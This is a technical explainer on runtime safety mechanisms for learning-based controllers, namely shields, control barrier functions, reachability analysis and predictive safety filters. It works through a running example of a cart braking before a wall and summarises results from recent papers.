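The threshold applies to each decision separately, so it does not limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step task in which the agent chooses at each step between action A, which is always safe, and action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The specification allows a failure probability of at most 0.1 over the four steps, so the agent may take B only once. But at every step, taking B and then only A carries a risk of 0.1, so the shield allows B each time. An agent that always takes B fails with probability 1 −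 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness because they see problems with the alternatives. A rule that remembers earlier risks would allow B only once, but such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They also restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived. Forbidding B altogether works in this example, but in other systems the same approach could leave the agent with no allowed actions even though a safe policy exists.

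A verifier that checks all four actions together can calculate their total risk. The sequence B, B, A, A has a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, so the verifier would reject the second B. This works only if the limit covers everything the controller executes. If the controller executes one action and then checks a new four-step sequence against a fresh limit of 0.1, it can again take B every time. Even if it executes whole sequences, two sequences with one B each have a combined risk of 19 percent over eight steps.

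The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) checks each action against a *violation budget*, the probability of failure that is still allowed. Each action must come with a budget for every state it could lead to. A failed state needs a budget of 1, and any other state needs at least the probability of failure under the safest policy from there. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget.

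In the four-step task, the budget starts at 0.1. If the agent takes B and the next state receives a budget b, the rule requires

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.1

so b must be 0. An agent that survives B therefore has to take A from then on. With an initial budget of 0.2, it would have 0.111 left after the first B and 0.012 after the second. The first remainder is slightly more than 0.2 − 0.1, because it applies only if the agent has survived. The shield also allows random choices, so the agent could take B a third time with a probability of up to about 12 percent. The total risk would then be exactly 0.2.

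Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows stays within the overall limit. If the shield uses the exact minimum risk for each state, then under mild conditions the best policy it allows earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The shield needs memory because two agents in the same state may have different risk budgets.

### When the probabilities are unknown

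Engineers rarely know the exact probability that an action will fail, and a shield can be unsafe if it treats an estimate from data as exact. If an action has not failed in ten trials, its estimated risk is zero, but a 95 percent confidence interval of the kind that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use extends to 31 percent. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 3.6 percent. A shield that compares the upper limit with a 10 percent threshold would reject the action after ten trials and allow it after 100.

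Their *robust shield* replaces each unknown probability with such an interval and assumes the worst values inside it. The guarantee holds only if all the intervals are correct at once, so each must be wider than in this example. Data alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible, so the engineers must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for every transition that can.

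Tests of the shield covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields that treated estimates as exact often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it but earned less reward with few samples, and sometimes the data were too sparse to build a shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is the main evidence for the guarantee.

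### The cost of checking every action

A shield for a small finite model can look up the allowed actions in a table. Shields for continuous states often have to evaluate logical formulas at every step. In *model predictive shielding*, the shield simulates a fallback at runtime.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much computing time a shield adds for five neural networks that steered a particle around obstacles. None of the networks had collided in 100 initial trials, but formal verification found unsafe inputs for all of them. Collisions did occur in later runs without a shield, and adding one prevented them. The shield changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions but multiplied computing time by 31 to 40.

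To reduce this overhead, they looked for situations where a network needs no shield. A program divides the network's possible inputs into regions and uses sampling to find those where the network always seems to act safely. A formal verifier then tries to prove that the network is safe in each of those regions. At runtime, the shield operates only outside the regions where the proof succeeded.

The shield was active for 29 to 45 percent of the time, and computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded network. Formal verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network but had to run only once. In a second task, robot navigation, the overhead fell from more than 4 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. The researchers skipped formal verification there and relied on the sampling step, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

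The proved regions in this method apply to one particular network, so engineers have to repeat the verification after retraining it. Ordinary shields have the advantage of remaining valid if the source of proposed actions changes.

Its successor, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), extends the approach to robots controlled by large pretrained models, which are far too big for formal verification. The policy is divided into two parts. A large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also receives data from safety sensors and chooses the action. The small network has only two layers of 32 units. The verifier looks for regions in which this network acts safely for every list the large model could send.

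| Task | Inputs certified as safe | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The shield reduced violations from at most 2.7 percent to zero in all four cases. Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, but the pretrained robot model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only about one action in 90. The certified share did not predict this loss, since it was higher for that model than for the custom one. The loss depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified regions and how the replacements affect its task.

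The proved guarantee is weaker than the test results. It limits the unsafe share of the certified volume to at most 0.5 percent, with 99.99 percent confidence. But a robot does not visit all inputs equally often. If it visits some of them ten times as often as it would under a uniform distribution, the bound on violations for the custom indoor model rises from about 0.4 to 3.9 percent of steps.

On a real indoor robot, the shielded policy had no collisions in 18 runs, whereas 27.8 percent of runs without the shield ended in a collision. The success rate was 61.1 percent in both cases. With only 18 runs, the shielded policy's true collision rate could still be as high as about 15 percent.

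Each safety rule in these experiments applies to a single step. For example, one rule forbids driving forward when an obstacle is too close. Single-step rules are reasonable for the indoor robot, which moves about 6 cm per step and has no momentum in the model. A single-step rule for the cart would have to account for its full stopping distance.

A shield can also save time by using a simpler test. The shields in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) compare each command from the neural policy with that of a verified linear controller. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the shield uses the linear controller's command. An earlier design predicted the next state and tested it with a fourth-degree polynomial. The new shields reduced time overhead by a factor of 2.2 and memory use by a factor of 3.9, and intervened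 1.5 times less often.

Across eight simulated systems, the unshielded networks violated safety in an average of 7.9 percent of runs, and neither type of shield allowed a violation. But Shi and colleagues chose the threshold by testing it in simulation. Their proof covers the linear controller acting alone, but not runs in which the network repeatedly issues slightly different commands. A command can be close to a safe one and still be unsafe. For example, if the cart is 4.5 m from the wall and moving at speed 3, it stops in time if it brakes at full strength but crashes if it brakes at 90 percent.

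### Changing obstacles and smoother motion

A shield for one map is of little use to a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles is impractical, because a field of view with 400 grid cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements. The *dynamic shields* of Corsi and colleagues use one precomputed shield per cell. At runtime, a dynamic shield allows only the actions that the shields for all occupied cells allow.

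Combining separate shields can create dead ends. For example, if the robot can avoid one obstacle only by going left and another only by going right, it has no safe action. The algorithm therefore removes states without allowed actions and works backwards again, as in the original game. This is faster than starting over because the separate shields have already ruled out many actions.

Preparing the shields took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Updating them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than recomputing the shield. The model's control step was 0.1 seconds, so the slower updates would not keep up with the robot in real time.

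The shield treats the edge of the visible area as a wall, since there may be obstacles beyond it. The previous shield stays in use until the new one can guarantee safety from the current position. Corsi and colleagues prove that this works if all obstacles are stationary, although the robot sometimes got stuck in simulation. Under this rule, a cart that can see only 5 m ahead could travel at speed 2 but never accelerate to speed 3. Accelerating would leave it 2.5 m from the edge of its view, and it would need 4.5 m to stop.

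Other specifications restrict how the system moves as well as where it goes. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) build shields that also limit speed, acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Suppose the cart's acceleration may change by at most 1 m/s² from one second to the next. A cart that has just accelerated must then coast for a second before it can brake, so from speed 3 it needs 7.5 m to stop. At 7 m and speed 3, the cart is therefore safe if it has just coasted, but not if it has just accelerated.

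The shield therefore has to store part of the system's history. If the model records only positions, the shield needs the last three, including the current one, to enforce a limit on jerk, the third derivative of position. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, a limit on the k-th derivative requires k positions. The number of possible histories grows quickly with k, so they compute the shield in stages. They first rule out unsafe positions, then unsafe speeds, and so on, which leaves fewer histories to check in later stages.

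On a grid of about 65,000 positions with limits up to the fourth derivative, this method took 24 seconds, while the other two exceeded the one-minute time limit. In a variant with higher speeds and looser limits, the early stages ruled out nothing, and all three methods exceeded the time limit.

### How much depends on the model

A shield can keep a drone out of every state that the model labels as a collision, but this doesn't protect the drone if its vision system misses an obstacle, a limit that Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge. Permissive shields are particularly sensitive to model errors because they let the system go to the edge of the safe set. At 4.5 m from the wall and speed 3, the cart can only just stop. If its brakes have 90 percent of their modelled strength, it needs 5 m and hits the wall. A system that leaves the winning region may have no allowed actions left, so designers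 also need an emergency rule, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action.

One reply to this objection is that the model can be much simpler than the real system. It needs only the features that affect safety, so a drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far larger ones.

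Designers can also build uncertainty into the model. The two-player game needs a list of possible outcomes but no probabilities, so it can include weak brakes as one of the environment's choices. Robust shields use data to estimate the range of possible probabilities, and dynamic shields treat unseen areas as obstacles. In the two-part robot policy, the certificate covers every output of the large model, including outputs based on hallucinated objects, but only if the safety sensors are calibrated correctly.

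These measures make the shield intervene earlier and protect only against errors within the assumed range. A shield designed for brakes at 90 percent strength keeps at least 5 m free at speed 3, but a cart with brakes at 80 percent needs 5.6 m to stop.

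## How does a control barrier function keep a system inside a safe set?

A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It limits how fast the system may approach the boundary, so it can intervene earlier and more gently than a shield, which changes nothing until an action would take the system out of the set. For the cart, h = d − v²/2 is the gap that would remain after full braking. When the distance d is 10 m and the speed v is 3, h is 5.5 m.

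Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out what is now the standard condition. At every moment, the input must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 0.5, h may fall by up to 2.75 m per second when it is 5.5 m, by 0.5 m per second when it is 1 m, and not at all when it is zero. The general definition replaces αh with any strictly increasing function α(h) that is zero at h = 0.

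### Why the system stays in the set

If h falls as fast as the condition allows, it decays exponentially as h(0)e^(−αt). Any input that meets the condition keeps h on or above this curve. If h starts at 5.5 m and α = 0.5, the curve falls to about 2.0 m after two seconds and 0.04 m after ten. The curve never reaches zero, so the cart never leaves the safe set.

For a general α(h), the proof uses Nagumo's theorem from the 1940s. On the boundary, where h = 0, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0. Nagumo showed that, under mild technical conditions, a system cannot leave the set if h never decreases on the boundary.

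Some earlier barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions*. Under that rule, the cart would have to brake fully whenever it moved towards the wall, even from a kilometre away. The newer condition lets h fall while the cart is far enough from the wall.

### Correcting the input by degrees

In continuous time, the cart's gap shrinks at rate v and its speed changes at rate a, so

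ḣ = −v − va = −v(1 + a)

For a cart moving towards the wall, the condition becomes

a ≤ −1 + αh/v

Suppose the source proposes coasting (a = 0) at 10 m and speed 3. With α = 0.5, the limit is −0.083, so the filter brakes slightly. With α = 1, the limit is 0.83, so the filter leaves coasting unchanged. The table shows the highest acceleration the filter permits at speed 3, given that the motor cannot exceed 1.

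| Gap (m) | h (m) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | −0.08 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 7 | 2.5 | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.92 | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| 4.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A smaller α makes the filter act sooner. It starts to correct a coasting cart 10.5 m from the wall for α = 0.5, 7.5 m for α = 1 and 6 m for α = 2. All three settings protect the same safe set and require full braking at its edge. If every proposed action is to coast and α = 1, the cart comes within 10 cm of the wall after about five seconds, then creeps closer without touching it.

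With several inputs, such as steering and braking, many combinations may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the proposal u_prop by solving a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

The constraint is linear because ḣ depends linearly on the input in the systems this method covers. Without input limits, a simple formula gives the solution. Coasting at 10 m lowers h by 3 m per second, which exceeds the limit set by α = 0.5 by 0.25 m per second. Each unit of braking reduces the rate of decrease by 3 m per second, so the filter adds 0.25/3 ≈ 0.083 units of braking.

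Such programs are quick to solve. Ames and colleagues report that related controllers ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars.

### How a check on the present covers the future

The filter checks only how fast h is changing now, without simulating the next four seconds or using the source's future proposals. The guarantee covers the future because someone has proved beforehand that every state in the set has an available input that satisfies the condition. For the cart, the proof is that full braking gives ḣ = 0, which meets the condition for any α whenever h ≥ 0.

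Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls a function without such a proof a *candidate* barrier function and criticises papers that treat candidates as valid. Doing so makes the safety theorem circular, because the theorem assumes that a safe input always exists. Even a million successful trials would not prove the function valid, since the next one could still fail.

Kim also finds that some demonstrations use robots that are safe anyway. If a controller could set the cart's speed directly, with no inertia, the cart could stop instantly and the gap d would be a valid barrier function. A successful test on such a robot is weak evidence that the method would work on one that needs 4.5 m to stop.

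A planner can also apply the same condition to a longer plan, discarding any state or movement that violates it. Kim notes that a conservative barrier function may leave the planner with no route even when a collision-free one exists. Safety also depends on the robot following the plan closely.

### Limited brakes and indirect inputs

If we choose h = d for the cart, then ḣ = −v. The acceleration a does not appear in ḣ because it affects the gap only through the speed, so no choice of a can change ḣ at that instant. Most position limits on robots have this problem.

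One remedy is to apply the barrier condition twice, as in the *exponential barrier functions* that Ames and colleagues describe. The first application requires −v ≥ −pd, or v ≤ pd, where p plays the role of α. The second treats pd − v as a new barrier function, whose rate of change does depend on a. A simulated robot used this method to walk across stepping stones. Its foot had to land within a given range, which restricts only the end of a step. The designers turned this into a condition that applies throughout the step by keeping the foot inside one circle and outside another, so it could land only on the stone.

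The construction can require more braking than the cart can produce. When v = pd, the cart must brake at a rate of pv. With p = 1, the supposedly safe set includes a cart 3 m from the wall moving at 3 m/s. The filter would require braking of 3 m/s², but the cart's maximum is 1 m/s², so a collision is certain. Reducing p to 1/3 and limiting the speed to 3 m/s keeps the required braking within that maximum, but the cart must then stay at least 9 m from the wall at top speed, twice the distance it needs to stop.

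Kim describes this trade-off as a choice of α and warns that a steep α makes the condition harder to satisfy. That warning holds for p, which also determines the set. If h is already fixed, a larger α only loosens the condition inside the set.

A less wasteful solution is to build the input limit into h, as the cart's stopping distance does. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues simulated a cruise control system that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. Their first barrier function ignored limits on wheel force, and the car exceeded typical comfort limits when it accelerated and braked. They then derived barrier functions that account for the distance needed to brake within those limits. For lane keeping, they used the same formula as the cart's, but for sideways motion. It is the distance to the edge of the permitted zone minus ẏ²/(2a_max), where ẏ is the sideways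 speed and a_max is the greatest permitted sideways acceleration.

They left open how to design such functions for general systems with input limits. A decade later, *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) still finds no general way to construct them for nonlinear systems. If the dynamics are polynomial, an optimisation method called sum-of-squares programming can search for a polynomial h and prove it valid. Engineers can also derive h from a fallback manoeuvre.

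*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact runtime test of whether any input within the limits satisfies a single barrier condition. For a system with n inputs, the algorithm finds the best combination of input values after examining at most 2n breakpoints. General-purpose solvers can stop without an answer for numerical reasons, and this method distinguishes such a failure from a true lack of permitted inputs. But it tests only the current state, so it cannot replace the proof that h is valid.

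The theorem also requires the input to be *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that a small change in the state cannot cause a disproportionately large change in the input. Ames and colleagues proved that their quadratic program meets this requirement without input limits, but they did not prove it with input limits.

### Inputs held between decisions

A digital controller holds each input until its next decision, but the condition ḣ ≥ −αh applies at every instant. The cart's controller decides once a second. With α = 2, the filter lets the cart coast at 7 m with a speed of 3 m/s. One second later the cart is at 4 m, where a collision is unavoidable. In continuous time, the filter would have started braking at 6 m.

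Setting α = 1 keeps this coasting cart safe, but not a cart whose source proposes accelerating. When the cart is 10 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, the filter allows an acceleration of 0.83 m/s². After one second at that acceleration, the cart is 6.6 m from the wall but needs 7.3 m to stop.

A discrete-time barrier function limits the change over a whole step instead. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a condition of this kind, which in the sign convention used here reads

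h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), with γ between 0 and 1

With γ = 1, this condition is the shield's test that the next state is in the safe set. With γ = 0.5, the filter also limits how much of the margin the cart can use in one step. At 10 m and speed 3, it reduces a proposed a = 0 to −0.07, which leaves h at half its current value of 5.5 m. The condition now contains a², so the filter no longer solves a quadratic program. For more complicated systems, the optimization problem can become much harder to solve.

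The discrete condition does not constrain the system between steps, as Hsu and colleagues warn. If a cart 0.1 m from the wall and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s brakes fully for a second, its calculated path goes 2.5 cm past the wall and then returns to 0.1 m from it. A monitor that compared only the two end points would miss the collision. The remedy is to add a margin for the worst case within a step, or to decide more often.

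### Disturbances and recovery

Outside the safe set, h is negative, so the condition ḣ ≥ −αh requires h to rise. Ames and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because the filter steers the system back after noise or a modelling error pushes it out.

The cart's h does not allow such recovery. Full braking can stop h from falling but cannot make it rise while the cart is moving towards the wall. Once h is negative, the filter requires more braking than the cart can produce. This follows from using the largest safe set, since no state outside it is recoverable.

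A barrier function that assumes weaker brakes leaves some braking strength in reserve. If it assumes 80 percent of full strength, the function is h = d − v²/1.6, which requires 5.6 m at speed 3. If a gust pushes the cart to 5 m at that speed, one second of full braking brings it to 2.5 m at speed 2, which is on the boundary of the smaller set.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances a slightly enlarged set remains invariant. If a disturbance can lower ḣ by up to w, a system that starts in the original set keeps h above −w/α. With w = 0.2 m/s and α = 1 s⁻¹, h can fall as far as 0.2 m below zero. The designer can either allow for this overrun in advance or require ḣ ≥ −αh + w. Both options work only if the inputs are strong enough to satisfy the condition on ḣ.

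### The link with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set by giving each state a value V. Let g(x) measure how far state x is from failure, which for the cart is the gap d. V is the smallest value that g will ever take if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. In discrete time, it satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over inputs of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

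As with a shield, the calculation works backwards until nothing changes, but it starts with V = g and produces a distance instead of a yes or no. Without disturbances, the best policy for the cart is full braking, and the smallest gap the cart then reaches is d − v²/2, so its h is the value function.

A barrier function need not describe the largest safe set, as the version for weaker brakes shows. Hsu and colleagues note that V is a valid barrier function wherever it is continuously differentiable. A filter that switches to the safest action only at the boundary can make the system jerk back and forth if the source keeps sending actions that would take it out of the safe set. Using V as a barrier function in the quadratic program avoids this because the correction increases gradually.

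The grid method can handle only about six variables because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, six variables need 10¹² points, and the twelve variables of a quadrotor drone need 10²⁴.

*VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) therefore trains a neural network to approximate V. The training examples come from a search through sequences of extreme inputs, such as full braking or full acceleration for the cart, because the best input at each instant is always an extreme one. The network's design ensures that h never exceeds g, so it cannot label a collision as safe. It could still label a state safe when a collision has not yet happened but is unavoidable. In a hardware test, a mobile robot used the learned function to avoid pedestrians.

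### Proving a learned barrier function valid

Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) explain in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers learn barrier functions because writing one by hand takes expertise and the designer rarely knows how large the safe set could be. Training usually penalises violations of the barrier condition only at sampled states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) points out that a few errors would be acceptable in ordinary machine learning but invalidate a certificate.

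A verifier has to check that the network h is negative at every failure state, and that every state with h ≥ 0 has an input that satisfies the condition. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small regions and computes simple upper and lower bounds on the network and its slope in each. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether both checks hold in a region, the program splits that region and tries again. It can also prove that a candidate barrier function is invalid.

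The method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two benchmarks, compared with 11 and 30 minutes for the logic solver dReal. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in under two and a half minutes, while dReal timed out. The method accounts for input limits, which a safety filter needs. But its slowest test, on a network with only two layers of 64 units, took 36 minutes and more than three million regions. The number of regions depends on the system and how close the condition comes to failing, as well as on the size of the network.

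A network is easier to verify if it is trained with verification in mind. A common approach is to train the network, search for states that violate the condition, add them to the training data and repeat. *Certified training* uses the verifier's bounds during training instead. On a quadrotor problem in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states, so no separate verification stage is needed.

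Formal safety proofs now cover some systems with thousands of variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The method requires a *monotone* system, in which increasing any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. It also requires that if a state is unsafe, every state with higher values is unsafe too. The method then needs to check only the worst corner of each region, and under mild assumptions the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

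The cart is a monotone system if its state is its speed and its closeness to the wall, because starting closer or faster never leaves it further away or slower later. Many other systems are not monotone, though Alavi and colleagues note that engineers can often embed them in larger systems that are.

A drone among obstacles is harder to keep safe, partly because the obstacles change from place to place. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) learn one barrier function for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, using coordinates relative to a single obstacle. The filter applies this function once per obstacle, so it works on new maps without retraining. They prove that a function valid in relative coordinates is valid for every obstacle of the same family, provided the coordinates contain enough information to predict their own changes.

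A barrier function for an aircraft that steers by tilting its thrust must account for the aircraft's direction of approach to an obstacle, as well as its distance and speed. An aircraft approaching from below can slow down only by cutting thrust and letting gravity act, while one approaching from above can brake with its engines. In tests, aircraft whose barrier functions used only distance and speed hit obstacles.

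The transfer theorem is proved, but it has not been proved to apply to the trained network, because Bhave and Khound checked the barrier condition only at sampled states and assumed that one input can satisfy the conditions for all obstacles at once. The guarantee also ends if the drone leaves the region they checked. In deployment, the controller has extra safeguards for operating in discrete time, which the theory does not cover.

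## How do filters that simulate a fallback certify longer stretches of action?

A filter can test a proposed action by simulating what would happen if a known fallback took over afterwards. It accepts the action only if the fallback would avoid failure and bring the system to a state where it can safely remain. These states form the *terminal set*. For the cart, it contains every resting position in front of the wall.

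A filter that simulates a fallback lets the cart leave this set as long as the cart could still come to rest. At 10 m and speed 3, the filter simulates one second of coasting followed by three of full braking. The simulated cart stops 2.5 m from the wall, so the filter accepts coasting. At 7 m and the same speed, the simulated cart ends half a metre beyond the wall, so the filter rejects coasting. Unlike a shield, the filter needs no precomputed table or formula for the whole safe set.

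### Why the last accepted plan is enough

Suppose the filter has stored a plan that would keep the system safe forever from its current state. At each step, it searches for a new safe plan that begins with the proposed action. If it finds one, it stores the new plan and executes its first action. Otherwise, it executes the next action of the old plan. Either way, the rest of the stored plan starts from the next state and is still safe. By induction, the filter always has a safe plan if it had one at the start, such as staying parked for a cart that starts out parked.

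The argument does not depend on how the filter searches for new plans, or on whether it finds any. If a search runs out of time, the filter treats it as a failure and continues with the old plan. At 10 m, the cart's filter stored the plan "coast, brake, brake, brake, stay at rest". At 7 m, it can't find a new plan that starts with coasting, so it moves on to the first braking action in the stored plan.

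The induction does require the system to arrive where the plan predicted. For now, assume that the model is exact.

### Searching for an escape

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use an optimisation program to search for the plan. Their *predictive safety filter* considers all sequences of N actions that obey the limits on states and inputs and end in the terminal set. From these it selects the one whose first action u₀ is closest to the proposed action u_prop:

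minimise ‖u_prop − u₀‖ over all safe N-step plans

The filter executes u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step. If a safe plan can start with the proposed action, the distance is zero and the filter passes the action unchanged. The later actions in the plan are only a fallback, and the filter may never execute them.

When the cart is 7 m from the wall at speed 3 and the source proposes coasting, the filter brakes as gently as it can, with a = −1/6. That leaves the cart 4.08 m from the wall at speed 2.83, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop over the next three seconds. Because the filter corrected so little, the cart must then brake almost fully until it stops at the wall.

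Sometimes no plan of the full length N exists, even though one existed a step earlier. This can happen because Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that, from any state in the terminal set, a known controller can respect all the limits forever. The system may leave the set again, so the filter can't always extend an old plan by one step. When no full-length plan exists, the filter solves the problem with a horizon of N − 1, for which the rest of the old plan is a solution. If necessary, it keeps shortening the horizon until the system reaches the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

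Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that a learning algorithm had to swing from hanging to upright. Upright was 180 degrees and the angle could not exceed 185, so there was little room to overshoot. The terminal set contained only slow movements near the hanging position. After eight attempts, the pendulum reached the upright position without having broken a limit. The same learning policy broke the limits when it ran without the filter. The filter's model also learned from the data, and as it improved, the filter intervened less often.

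### Simulating a fixed fallback

Solving an optimisation problem at every step can take too long, particularly for nonlinear systems. In *model predictive shielding*, the fallback is a fixed policy, so the filter only has to simulate it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), the filter simulates the proposed action for one step and then the fallback for up to N steps. If the simulated system reaches the terminal set without a failure, the filter executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback's action. At 7 m, the cart therefore brakes fully for one second, as it did under the shield. The source can regain control before the cart has stopped.

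Bastani divides the fallback into a recovery policy, which might bring a walking robot to a standstill, and an equilibrium policy, which would keep it standing. Engineers have to prove only the equilibrium policy safe. They can train the recovery policy by trial and error because the filter simulates it before relying on it, so a poor one causes more interventions but no accidents. At the other extreme, Hsu and colleagues point out that model predictive shielding becomes the least restrictive filter possible if it has the best safety policy and the largest safe set.

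The equilibrium policy needs more care if the resting state is unstable. For example, the slightest push topples a pole balanced upright on a cart. Bastani uses a feedback controller for such cases and computes a region around the balanced position in which the controller is provably safe. That region serves as the terminal set.

The filter in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) instead accepts an action only if a planner finds a way back from the next state to the current one. If no system can leave an unsafe state, a successful return proves that the next state was safe. The filter therefore needs a simulator but no list of failures. In 300,000 simulated runs of ten steps each, it never accepted an unsafe action, but it rejected many safe ones. Allowing the planner to miss the original state by 0.15 instead of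 0.075 cut wrong rejections from about 264,000 to 28,000. A larger tolerance also makes the filter more likely to accept an unsafe action, because getting near the original state doesn't prove that the system can return to it.

### Turning the fallback into a barrier function

A simulated fallback can also provide a valid control barrier function when inputs are limited, as Chen, Jankovic and colleagues explain in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021). The function h(x) is the smaller of the system's lowest safety margin during the fallback and the margin by which it would end inside the terminal set. For the cart under full braking, this gives h = d − v²/2, the same function as before. More complicated systems have no such formula, so the filter calculates h by simulation at every step.

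The filter executes whichever input is closest to the proposal without reducing these margins too quickly. It can always find one because the fallback's own input meets this condition, and the motors and brakes can produce it. If the system follows the fallback for a moment, it stays on the trajectory that the filter has just simulated, so the predicted margins along it do not change.

The safe set depends on the length of the simulation. If the filter simulates only two seconds of braking, it has to exclude a cart at speed 3, even a kilometre from the wall, because the cart cannot stop in that time. A longer simulation can enlarge the set but never shrink it, though it takes more computing time. The filter also checks the margins only at selected moments along the simulated trajectory, so it needs an allowance for how much they could shrink between checks.

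### Approving several steps before the fallback

A filter can also simulate several proposed actions before the fallback takes over. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) develops the mathematics of one such filter, *gatekeeper*, which takes a whole proposed trajectory. For each possible time of switching to the fallback, it simulates the proposed trajectory up to that time and the fallback afterwards. A combined trajectory is valid if it avoids every failure and reaches the terminal set within a fixed time after the switch. gatekeeper commits to the valid trajectory that departs least from the proposal. If none is valid, the system continues along the trajectory it committed to earlier.

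If the cart starts 10 m from the wall and proposes to coast for four seconds, the proposal is valid only if the cart switches to the fallback after one second. If it started 20 m away and proposed to coast for longer, it could coast for up to five seconds before switching. It would then be 5 m from the wall and need 4.5 m to stop.

A filter that looks further ahead can allow more actions. Suppose the wall is far away, but the track crosses a road between 7 and 8 m ahead of the cart. The cart may roll over the crossing but must not stop on it. If the cart coasts for one second at speed 3 and then brakes, it stops after 7.5 m, in the middle of the road. If it coasts for two seconds before braking, it stops after 10.5 m, on the other side. Model predictive shielding tests only the one-second coast, so it rejects coasting and applies the brakes. The gatekeeper filter finds the two-second coast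 and lets the cart continue.

After the first second, however, braking immediately would stop the cart on the road. Its safety now depends on the second coasting action, which came from the untrusted source. The filter therefore has to store that action and execute it unless it finds another valid plan. It can't rely on querying the source again, because a source such as a language model might propose a different action.

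Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much worse the chosen trajectory can be than the best safe one. The bound is the total penalty for departing from the proposal after the switch. If each second of departure has a penalty of 1, the cart's bound is 3 for the four-second proposal from 10 m. If plans can change action only at one-second intervals, no safe plan departs for less time, so the actual loss is zero. The bound is loose because it is measured against a plan that follows the whole proposal, even if that plan is unsafe. For a formation flight past obstacles and weapons engagement zones, the method found nearly optimal trajectories in 1 percent of the time a general-purpose optimiser needed.

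### When nobody has verified the fallback

In the older Simplex architecture, a decision module switches between an unverified advanced controller and a simpler baseline controller. Engineers have to prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe, which is difficult for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking the baseline controller's output at runtime.

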